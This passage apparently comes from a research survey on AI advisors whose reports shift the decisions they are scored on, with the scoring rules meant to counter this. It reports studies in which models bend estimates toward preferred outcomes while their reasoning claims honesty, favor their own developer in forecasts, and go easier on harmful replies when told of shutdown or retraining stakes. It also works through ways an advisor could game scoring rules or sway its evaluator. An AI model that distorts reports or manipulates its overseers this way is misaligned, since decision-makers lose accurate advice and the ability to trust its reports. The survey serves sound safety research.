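In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for interests that nobody had assigned to the models. They asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and asked for the single most accurate figure. In some versions, the user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other versions swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer when there was no bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored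 the bet would send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the side of the threshold that led to the good donation about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time, the lowest rate among the leading models tested. Both versions used the same threshold and differed only in which side led to the good donation, so the result can't be explained by models reasonably treating the threshold as a clue to the true answer. It shows the influence motive in models that had no instruction to favor either outcome.

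The models' written reasoning was often misleading about this distortion. In one run, an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots would lead to the good donation. In a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million as the model assumes fewer spots per giraffe. The summary describes 48 million as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed." Qwen and Gemini models more often acknowledged that they were aiming for the good donation.

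Any one of those revisions could be defended, but the choice of when to stop revising introduces bias. Someone who checks a restaurant bill only when it looks too high will catch only the errors that cost him money, even if he never means to cheat. Betley and colleagues found that models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold. The models may have learned this motivated reasoning from human writing, which contains plenty of it, but the distortion still depends on what is at stake.

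Some of the effect may come from the models favoring the user. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models still leaned toward letting the user pick, though less than in the original version. One of the largest effects came from a version with no charity, in which the user and the friend would have to run 200 meters naked if the estimate fell on one side of the threshold.

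A bet about giraffe spots is an odd request, and most models recognized the note as an attempt at manipulation. Adding the standing instructions from the Claude website often greatly reduced Claude's bias. The results also can't be used to rank the models by honesty, because GPT-5.6 may have weaker preferences about donations and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models.

### Forecasts, evidence and verdicts

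Another of their tests used a realistic request for a forecast. A user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which develops Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google, its developer.

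Some replies treated this as a question about the named company, which would be a legitimate reason for the answers to differ. In a related test, the user asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models, and the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet, so that reason didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic.

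Some models change a forecast when they learn that a decision depends on it, although Betley and colleagues describe many of the models' biases as small. On the bubble question, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected its forecast.

None of these tests varied how much weight the decision-maker gave the estimate. Our formula predicts that an advisor with partial influence will exaggerate most. An experimenter could check this on a language model by changing just one sentence in the prompt.

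An advisor can also slant its advice by choosing which evidence to cite. In another test, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Citing the paper is reasonable in both cases, so a reader can detect the slant only by comparing many replies. Fable did mention a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its replies about offers from Anthropic.

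Models distorted their answers less when the task left them less discretion. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two weekend activities. The correlation between the model's earlier rating of an activity and how often it chose that activity was 0.82. When the model could get random digits from a clock, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads and tails have an obvious meaning, the correlation fell to 0.14.

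A model's report can also change with its consequences without serving any clear goal. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether other models' replies were safe, and sometimes added a sentence about what would follow from the scores. A version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful replies as unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences. It flagged 30.8% when told that low scores would shut the other model down, 26.0% when told they would lead to retraining, and 23.3% when told that high scores would earn release to millions of users. This looks more like a general softening when a prompt raises the stakes than like strategy. A strategy to protect the other model should have made the judge most lenient when shutdown was at stake, and a strategy to protect the public should have made it stricter before a wide release.

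### Advice on questions with no right answer

Many requests for advice have no factual answer that a model could misreport. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from student debt to software tools. They first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. In a fresh conversation, a user then said which side he leaned toward and asked for help thinking the question through.

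The model's replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when he leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when he leaned toward it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't state any view as its own.

The gap between 46% and 16% isn't evidence of dishonesty. An honest advisor who thinks a user is wrong should be more critical than one who agrees with him. The trouble is that the user may take the criticism for a neutral summary of the arguments. How often that could happen varied a great deal among models:

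| Model | Replies that criticized the user's position | Critical replies that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

The measure of disclosure is strict. Grok reached a verdict in nearly every reply but almost never presented it as its own opinion, so it scores close to zero. A user who reads that one option is better can still see which side the reply favors, so the 85% figure probably overstates how often users could not tell.

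On public policy, Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok moved toward pushing its own side. Claude Sonnet and Muse reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. But when forced to choose, Muse had taken a strong side on 73% of these questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse was withholding much more. All six models could argue either side forcefully on request, so the differences between them must come from how their developers trained them rather than from a lack of ability.

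### Looking inside the advisor

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so researchers can look inside it for traces of its own position, which they can't do with a human forecaster. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the user's position matched the model's own. Ministral followed the user's lean on public policy almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the side Ministral had chosen for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. If a forced choice counts as a belief, this is conformity in the strict sense, because the reply differed from a position still present in the model.

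The researchers then tested whether this internal signal affects the advice. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between agreeing and disagreeing with a request, and used it to push the model away from its own side while it wrote. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favor the model's own side, Qwen's average score fell from 1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. The full push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong shifted its advice in the same direction and left 96% of the replies usable.

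Pushing just as hard in a random direction didn't reverse the advice. The original push also had little effect when the user asked the model to argue for a particular side. So a model's own position seems to be one cause of its one-sided advice, at least in two of the three open-weight models.

That doesn't mean the advice is strategic. Nobody varied the models' incentives, and the models could have learned this behavior from human text, since people also tend to criticize views they disagree with. The probe may also be detecting something broader than agreement, such as the assistant character the models have learned to play.

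### Following analysts

Research suggests that financial analysts conform when they recommend stocks and tend toward optimism. Language models that read their reports can pick up both tendencies. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports, each several pages long, that opened with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Of these reports, 72% were bullish and only 26 were bearish. Hu and Zhao had language models give their own rating of each report with the original opening sentence, without it, and with a false rating in its place.

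| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Agreed with a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 96% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% |

High agreement without the rating is unsurprising, because the analyst wrote the rest of the report to support that rating. Moving a little closer once the rating appears could also be sensible, since the analyst may know things that aren't in the report. Agreement with the false ratings is harder to justify. GPT-5.1 disagreed with the real rating only 13% of the time when it was hidden, so coincidence can account for at most 13 of the 34 points. In the remaining cases, the model followed a single sentence over several pages of analysis that supported a different rating.

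The genuine ratings weren't worth much either. Hu and Zhao compared them with later stock returns, which they sorted into the same three categories, and the analysts were right 33% of the time. By our calculation, ratings handed out at random in the same proportions would have done about as well, and rating every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 33.0% with the ratings and 33.6% without them. Several small models did worse without the ratings, so they at least had some reason to lean on the analysts. (Accuracy rose a little for most models when Hu and Zhao also filtered opinionated sentences out of the reports.)

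The models earned nothing for agreeing, so the reputation motive doesn't explain why they agreed during the test. Training on people's preferences could have taught them to defer to stated opinions, and so could training on ordinary financial writing, which usually accepts analysts' ratings.

### Following the crowd

Conformity can compound when each AI system sees what earlier ones chose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* with 13 models, each in its own population. They gave every agent an invented persona with its own musical tastes. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents chose independently. In others, they could see how many recommendations each song had already received, and some of those populations also saw the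 most recommended songs listed first.

The design copies Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Visible counts moved the models' recommendations away from their independent choices about nine times as far, on average, as they moved people's choices in Music Lab, and about four times as far when popular songs were also listed first. In all 13 models, when popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

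People also recovered better than the language models. In 15 of 16 human groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than early downloads did. The models showed no consistent recovery, although a longer run might have produced one.

The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Reasoning models followed the crowd much less than the other models did. When popular songs came first, GPT-5's choices differed from independent choices only about as much as people's did.

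Someone who can try only four songs out of 48 has good reason to start with the popular ones, and the effect did shrink when Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12. But each population consisted of copies of one model. Even with different personas, 700 recommendations from such copies contain much less information than 700 independent opinions, so an agent that treats them as independent will be overconfident. The agents were probably not conforming strategically, because the experiment offered no reward for it.

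AI systems can even follow advice that they have the means to check. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models navigate 96 maps toward the highest reward. Even when the models could see the whole map, including every reward, misleading directions lowered Command A's success rate by 19 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 14, compared with no directions. The models had nothing to learn from the directions, so reasonable reliance on others can't explain the result. Neither is a current leading model, but an advisor would gain by exaggerating to a listener like this, whereas exaggeration gained nothing in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment.

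### Does wording alone change decisions?

An advisor could also mislead with true statements by emphasizing the wrong ones. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the American medical licensing exam. Participants then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could revise their answers.

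Participants changed 27.6% of their answers, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so relying on the models was reasonable on the whole. In 2.8% of cases, a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one. One participant had correctly noted that a patient with earwax could hear well, then changed the answer because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss.

Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes partly to the models' language. But the analyses differed in content as well as wording, and some of them were wrong. Participants may also have reconsidered for reasons unrelated to the analysis. The study with people therefore can't isolate the effect of wording.

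To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the people with two simulated decision-makers, both played by DeepSeek-V3.1. One was a careful reader who reasons by the rules of probability, and the other had common human biases. Both read analyses that the eight models had written from a shared list of facts. With analyses by Llama-3.1-8B, the careful reader was right 80% of the time and the biased reader 74%. With analyses by GPT-5.1, their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

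Even this comparison doesn't fully separate wording from content. The careful reader's accuracy ranged from 75% to 94% depending on which model wrote the analysis, but it should have been about the same for all of them if they had conveyed the same facts. The weaker models probably left out or muddled some facts. Poor writing is a likelier explanation than strategy, because nothing in the experiment rewarded the models for misleading anyone.

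Wording may matter less when the decision-maker is a capable AI system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether rewording a decision problem in equivalent terms changed how confident models had to be before they acted. The wording shifted that threshold in weaker models but had little effect on the strongest ones.

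## Which scoring rules keep forecasts honest when the forecasts change the decision?

An advisor that cares only about its Brier score will report honestly about tomorrow's rain, but the same score can lead it to lie about which of two projects a company should fund.

Suppose project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. The company funds the project with the higher forecast and scores the advisor only on that one, because it never learns how the other would have turned out. An honest forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B, so the advisor does better if the company funds B. It reports 0.05 for A and an honest 0.10 for B, and the company's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%. The advisor is not penalized for its false forecast of A, because the company never tries A.

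This advisor steers the company toward B only because B's outcome is easier to predict. With two projects, the Brier score favors the worse one whenever their chances of success add up to less than 1, so the problem arises mainly where most options fail, as with experimental drugs or start-ups. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.6, the better project would also be the more predictable one, and the advisor couldn't improve its expected score by lying.

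Paying forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts creates a different bias, because they can gain by steering the decision toward an option that others have misjudged. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed running a separate forecasting market for each possible action and canceling the bets on every action not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could abuse this. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

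Suppose a decision-maker asks a single advisor to forecast the outcome of each action, then always takes the action that looks best. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that she takes the best action. A symmetric rule pays as much for correctly predicting a failure as for correctly predicting a success. The result no longer applies if she chooses partly at random, pays more for good outcomes, or consults a second forecaster.

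Asking for a single forecast of what will actually happen would be no better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for this patient can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% brings the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or lower leaves the risk at 90%. The forecaster minimizes expected error by saying exactly 70%, which denies the patient the extra care.

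In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if it is conditional on the variable through which the forecast affects the outcome. Here that variable is the treatment, so the hospital should ask for the risk with the extra care and the risk without it. But an advisor rewarded for accuracy then has the same incentive as in the two-project case. Its expected squared error is 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.09 if not, so it discourages the care by claiming that it would raise the risk above 90%.

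### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the advisor's score by the probability of the action she took. Suppose the company funds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. It divides the squared error by 0.9 when it funds the first and by 0.1 when it funds the second. This exactly offsets how rarely it funds the less promising project, so the advisor's expected penalty is the sum of its expected squared errors on both projects, 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whichever one the company prefers. Reporting 0.05 for A would raise the expected penalty to 0.54.

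Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will give every question equal attention only if she might grade any of them and the ones she seldom grades count for more. They prove that no payment in a market can guarantee honesty unless every action has some chance of being chosen, because a forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an action that nobody will try. The same is true of a single advisor, except in rare cases.

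The drawback is that the company sometimes knowingly funds B, the less promising project, which cuts its chance of success from 50% to 46%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that a random rule can come close to always picking the best action by giving good actions a high probability. If the company chose B only 1% of the time, its chance of success would be 49.6%. But it would then multiply the squared error on B by 100. An advisor who honestly gave B a 10% chance would lose 81 points in the rare case that the company funded B and it succeeded.

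*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports simulations in which software agents that each held part of the relevant information learned from scores of this kind. But Hudson points out that very small probabilities would require very large amounts of training data. People also often can't commit to an action they know is bad, such as withholding care from one hospital patient in a hundred to keep a model's forecasts honest.

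### Paying for good outcomes

The decision-maker doesn't have to choose at random if she can reward the advisor more when the outcome is good. In the example, adding a one-point bonus to the Brier score whenever the funded project succeeds is enough. An honest forecast of p then has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. The advisor's expected score is higher if the company funds A, and the advisor still does best by forecasting A's chance of success accurately.

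Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every payment that works this way amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the decision-maker's project. The Brier score with a one-point bonus is equivalent to selling shares that each pay a dollar if the project succeeds, at a price that rises with every share sold. An advisor who expects a 50% chance of success buys until the price reaches 50 cents, so its purchases reveal its forecast.

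A smaller bonus may not be enough. With half a point for success, the score still favors the worse project whenever the two projects' chances of success add up to less than 0.5. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment based on the decision-maker's utility can make the combination strictly proper.

These payments can't reliably elicit much detail. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payments can strictly reward only two parts of a forecast, the recommendation and its expected value to the decision-maker. Suppose the best action is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, while a bad one always leads to the same outcome. An advisor rewarded for getting all the probabilities right would do better by recommending the bad action, because its outcome is certain. In practice, a decision-maker could probably add a small reward for detail, since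 it would lead the advisor to recommend the worse action only when two actions were almost equally good.

Someone also has to measure how good the outcome was. Hudson objects that people often struggle to specify what they value, and that an outcome might change their values or their ability to report them. A decision-maker could avoid part of this problem by judging the outcome afterward instead of specifying her values in advance. But an advisor rewarded according to her judgment has a reason to influence it.

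For cases with several advisors, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that nobody should be able to bet against the project by selling shares short, because an advisor with such a bet would gain from recommending a bad action.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A decision-maker who can't put a value on outcomes and won't choose at random can use two forecasters. In Hudson's scheme, each forecaster's score is its accuracy on the chosen action minus the average accuracy of the others, which here means its one rival. The same subtraction keeps forecasters honest in the lottery contests described earlier. If both forecasters know the true chances and report them, each scores zero whichever project the company funds. Neither benefits if the company picks a more predictable project, because both forecasters' accuracy would rise by the same amount.

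The company also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In one version, it takes the more favorable forecast for each project and funds the project that looks best. Suppose both forecasters put A at 0.05, so the company funds B and both score zero. If either forecaster had reported an honest 0.5 for A, the company would have funded A and that forecaster would have beaten its rival by 0.20. If one forecaster instead overstated B to get it funded, the other would win by reporting B honestly.

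Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best action and both forecasters report honestly about it, though they may be somewhat inaccurate about the actions it rejects. No other symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident. The company can handle a long list of options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the best one, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

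The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows that B has a 10% chance but its rival sincerely believes 60%, a company that uses the more favorable forecast will fund B, even if the first forecaster is honest.

Averaging the forecasts would prevent that mistake but allow another. If the rival puts B at 0.4 and both forecasters are honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The better-informed forecaster can get B funded by claiming that A has no chance, which lowers A's average to 0.25, and raising its own forecast for B very slightly. It then beats its rival by 0.09 on B, when the two would have tied on A. Like the trader who preferred solar, it gains by steering the company toward whatever others have misjudged. Two copies of the same model with the same information would come closer to meeting Hudson's assumption.

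In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tested the idea on small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions that looked best in the forecasts, and the training took account of how the forecasts affected that choice. Models trained only for accuracy became very accurate about the chosen action, but their forecasts across all eight actions improved at first and then got sharply worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, forecasts and decisions both kept improving.

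Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it worked faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering the choice. Hudson designed the experiment to reward manipulation, so the results show that zero-sum training can counteract that incentive, but they don't measure how often ordinary training creates it.

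The 2024 version also combines competition with random choice. With two or more forecasters, the decision-maker can randomize among only the actions she finds acceptable and still get honest forecasts for those actions, so she never has to risk a disastrous one.

### Scoring only the avoidable error

For a report r and a true chance p, the expected squared error is (r − p)² plus p(1 − p), which remains even when the report is honest. Only the second term makes the advisor prefer B. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the advisor on an unbiased estimate of the first term alone.

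Let r be the advisor's reported probability of success and p the true probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, an unbiased estimate of (r − p)² requires two independent trials. If y₁ and y₂ are the results, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) equals (r − p)² on average. When this product is the penalty, an honest advisor expects a penalty of zero on either project and has no reason to prefer the more predictable one. An online shop could use this rule to choose between two page designs, because it can show the chosen design to many customers. A company deciding on a merger can't use it, because it gets only one result.

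This rule is also fragile because the advisor still faces no penalty for lying about the rejected project. Even the slightest interest in B would be enough to make it understate A.

### Canceling the advisor's stake

None of the payments so far removes an advisor's motive to influence the decision. Suppose the advisor gains g points whenever the company funds B, measured on the same scale as the squared error. Under the random rule, it can report about 0.30 for both projects, with B slightly ahead. This adds 0.08 to its expected penalty but raises B's chance of funding from 10% to 90%, so the advisor benefits if g is above 0.10. With the bonus for success, it benefits from steering the company to B if g is above 0.24. Under zero-sum scoring with one honest rival, it benefits from claiming just over 0.5 for B if g is above 0.16, at least when the company uses the more favorable forecast. The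 company could scale up all its payments to outweigh the advisor's interest, but it would need to know roughly how large that interest was.

A decision maker who knows exactly how much a forecaster gains from a decision can subtract that amount from the forecaster's score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor books it. Suppose the kickback is $100, the mayor books the hall if the forecast is at least 50%, and the forecaster loses $1,000 times her squared error. If she believes the chance of rain is 40%, claiming 50% costs her $10 on average and earns her $100.

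The mayor can fix this by deducting $100 from the forecaster's pay whenever she books the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the squared error again makes honesty the best choice. Boutilier proves that every payment that keeps such a forecaster honest is a proper score minus the forecaster's stake in the decision. The mayor doesn't need to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can check afterward which venue the mayor chose. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it.

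The forecaster may prefer to stay out of such a scheme and hope that the mayor books the hall anyway. To be sure of her cooperation, the mayor would have to pay her enough that she expected at least $100 in total, including any kickback. This is expensive when the two have opposite interests and a lot is at stake, but it costs nothing when they want the same decision. An employer may also be able to require a forecast without paying extra.

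The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. If she deducts only $90, the forecaster still gains $10 from a booking and will claim 50% whenever her true estimate is at least 40%. With no deduction, she would claim 50% whenever her estimate was at least about 18%. Deducting nine tenths of the kickback therefore shrinks the range of estimates that the forecaster misreports by only about two thirds. Boutilier points out that the remaining lies do limited harm, because they occur near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues.

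Rain doesn't depend on where the mayor holds the ceremony, so her forecaster has no reason to prefer the more predictable venue. The company deciding whether to fund A or B faces both problems. In principle, it could solve them by choosing at random, dividing the score by the probability of its choice, and deducting g whenever it funds B.

### Setting the bar to allow for inflation

An overseer may be unable to subtract an AI agent's stake from its score. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, an agent forecasts the success of its own proposed action, and the overseer can choose only which reports to approve.

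Suppose a decision maker wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success. Her AI advisor's penalty is its squared error, and approval is worth 0.04 to it. If she approves every report of at least 0.6, an advisor that believes 0.4 can report 0.6 and raise its expected penalty by 0.2² = 0.04, which approval exactly offsets. She will then approve actions with as little as a 40% chance of success.

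She should put the bar at 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8 instead. Claiming 0.8 costs an agent (0.8 − p)², which is worth paying only if its belief p is at least 0.6:

| Agent's belief | Cost of claiming 0.8 | Report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.59 | 0.044 | 0.59 | No |
| 0.61 | 0.036 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.90 | no need to | 0.90 | Yes |

Agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 all report exactly 0.8, while those below 0.6 report honestly. The overseer still approves the same actions she would have approved if she could read their beliefs. But the reports will mislead anybody who uses them for another purpose. If beliefs are spread evenly, actions with a report of exactly 0.8 will succeed only about 70% of the time, and no correction can recover what each agent believed.

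To set the bar, the overseer needs to know only the scoring rule, her own break-even point and the value of approval to the agent, not how many good or bad proposals to expect. With a logarithmic score instead of squared error, the same break-even point and value of approval would put the bar at about 0.73.

She can also raise the chance of approval gradually, in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, and this works as well as a sharp cutoff. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any gentler slope leads to some wrong decisions, though the losses are tiny if it is only slightly gentler.

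The method fails if approval is worth too much to the agent. A report can't exceed 1, and claiming 1 lowers the expected score of an agent that believes 0.6 by only 0.16. If approval were worth 0.25, every agent with a belief above 0.5 would claim certainty. By our calculation, the overseer could still keep out the bad proposals by approving a random 64% of the agents that claimed certainty, but she would also reject more than a third of the good ones. Increasing the penalty for inaccuracy would be better, if she could do so.

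Misjudging the prize also causes errors. If the prize were 0.09 instead of 0.04, agents with beliefs above 0.5 would claim 0.8 and get approval. If it were 0.01, the overseer would reject honest agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7. The model also penalizes inaccurate reports whether or not the overseer approves, so somebody has to find out whether the rejected actions would have succeeded, perhaps by having a person carry them out. Otherwise the agent's score depends on the decision, as it did with the two projects.

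If the overseer could instead use Boutilier's deduction, subtracting 0.04 from the agent's score for each approval, the agent would report honestly and she could set the approval threshold at 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the deduction wouldn't improve her approvals, so it is worthwhile only if she or somebody else needs accurate probabilities.

### Grades that the advice cannot affect

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to ask about something the decision won't change. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, because new health measures could hardly affect the figures that soon. But the forecasts that matter most to a decision are often about its effects.

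When the outcome does depend on the decision, an advisor may also be able to influence how others judge that outcome. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives the example of a company that invites providers to submit plans for migrating a production system. A single language model could read the plans, choose a provider, judge later whether the work succeeded, and set the payment. A provider could then write a plan that persuaded the model to judge the provider's work favorably.

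Della Penna's solution is to let advice influence the decision but not the grade that determines the advisor's own payment. The grade could come from hidden tests, records of how the work went, or a later audit. This separation will seldom be perfect, so the paper gives a condition under which honest advice remains the best choice:

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the advisor would earn, if its report had no effect on the grade, by being honest than by giving any other advice. D is its interest in the decision, and L is the most its payment can change with the grade. The leakage ε is the most its report can change the probability of any set of grades. The leakage counts twice because the advisor can both manipulate the grade and pander to an evaluator's existing bias.

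Suppose honesty is worth an extra 0.10, the decision is worth 0.05 to the advisor, and its payment can vary by 1. With a leakage of 0.02, the right side is 0.09, which is below 0.10, so honesty is guaranteed. With a leakage of 0.03, the right side rises to 0.11 and the guarantee fails. The company could restore it by paying ten times as much, which raises the left side to 1 and the right side to 0.65. But once the leakage reaches 0.05, no payment is high enough, because a larger payment also increases the reward for influencing the evaluator.

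The company would then have to reduce the leakage itself. Randomly sending half the cases to an evaluator that never saw the advisor's report would halve it. Della Penna argues that when there are many possible grades, testing an evaluator from outside can't establish that the leakage is small. The evaluator's design has to limit how much any one report can change the result.

An advisor can still steer the decision when its grade is independent. Even if an incorruptible auditor had checked project B, the advisor would have earned a good score on it after talking the company out of A. Della Penna's condition assumes that some other rule already rewards honesty, and protects that rule from a biased or manipulable evaluator. The paper also leaves collusion among advisors unsolved.

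### What each remedy needs

Most of these remedies remove only the motive that the score creates. Only canceling the advisor's stake directly removes a motive to influence the decision.

| Remedy | What the decision-maker needs | Removes the motive the score creates? | Removes an influence motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Willingness to take any action, with known probabilities | Yes | No |
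| Bonus for good outcomes | A measure of how good the outcome was | Yes | No, but a large bonus can outbid it |
| Zero-sum scoring | Two or more forecasters with the same information | Yes | No |
| Scoring only avoidable error | Repeated, independent results of the chosen action | Yes | No |
| Deducting the stake | The advisor's stake in each decision | No | Yes |
| Higher approval bar | The scoring rule, the value of approval, and the results of rejected actions | No | No, but it corrects the decisions |
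| Independent grading | An evaluator that the advisor can barely influence | No | No, but it protects the payment |

Some of these requirements are easier to meet with AI advisors than with people. A developer can run two copies of a model on identical information, or try the same action many times in a simulation. But a model in everyday use receives no reward for its forecasts, so the developer has to apply the scoring rule during training and hope that the resulting behavior lasts.

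The hardest requirement is knowing the advisor's stake in the decision, especially if a model acquired it during training. An experimenter could measure this stake by training a model with a squared-error penalty, telling it the true chance of success in each test case, and finding the lowest chance at which it reports the 0.8 needed for approval. If that chance were 0.65, approval would be worth about 0.15², or 0.02, to the model.

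## Can the way advice is collected and combined reduce distortion?

A decision-maker who can't change her advisors' rewards can still change how she uses their reports. Suppose three advisors report 2, 3 and 4, and she acts on the average, which is 3. The highest advisor can move the average to 15 by reporting 40 instead of 4. If she acts on the median (the middle report) instead, the decision stays at 3. He could move the median only by reporting less than 3, which would take the decision further from the 4 he wants.

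Hervé Moulin generalized this idea in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). He considered decisions along a line, where each person has a favorite point and likes a decision less the further it is from that point in either direction. He showed that if a rule uses only the reported favorites, treats everyone alike and never lets anyone gain by misreporting, it must take the median of the reports and some fixed numbers chosen in advance. Those numbers can build in caution. Suppose three advisors report 2, 3 and 4, and the decision-maker adds two fixed votes at 1. The median of the five numbers is 2. Under this rule she goes above 1 only if all three advisors want her to, and then only as far as the most cautious one wants.

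Under Moulin's rules, people honestly report the decision they want, which may differ from what they believe. A hawk who expects 3% inflation but wants the committee to act as if it were 3.2% will report 3.2%. Taking the median gives her no reason to claim 12%, but her report is still biased, and if most advisors share her bias, the decision will be biased too.

Discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging limits the effect of exaggeration but does not eliminate it. With reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, dropping the highest and lowest leaves an average of 3. If the advisor who reported 4 now claims 40, the 40 is discarded and the 5 is kept, so the average rises only to 3.33. An advisor who wants a higher average still benefits from exaggerating. LIBOR's administrators discarded extreme quotes, but this did not prevent manipulation.

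### What the median throws away

Moulin also assumed that each person's favorite decision doesn't depend on what the others know. This is usually untrue of advisors, who are consulted because they have different information. If nine officials expect 2% inflation and a tenth has good evidence for 3%, the median forecast is 2% whatever she says. She has no reason to exaggerate, but her evidence also can't affect the result.

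The corporate board from the earlier example should invest according to the average of its three members' scores, but the median can differ substantially from that average. If the scores are 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5 and the median is 3.

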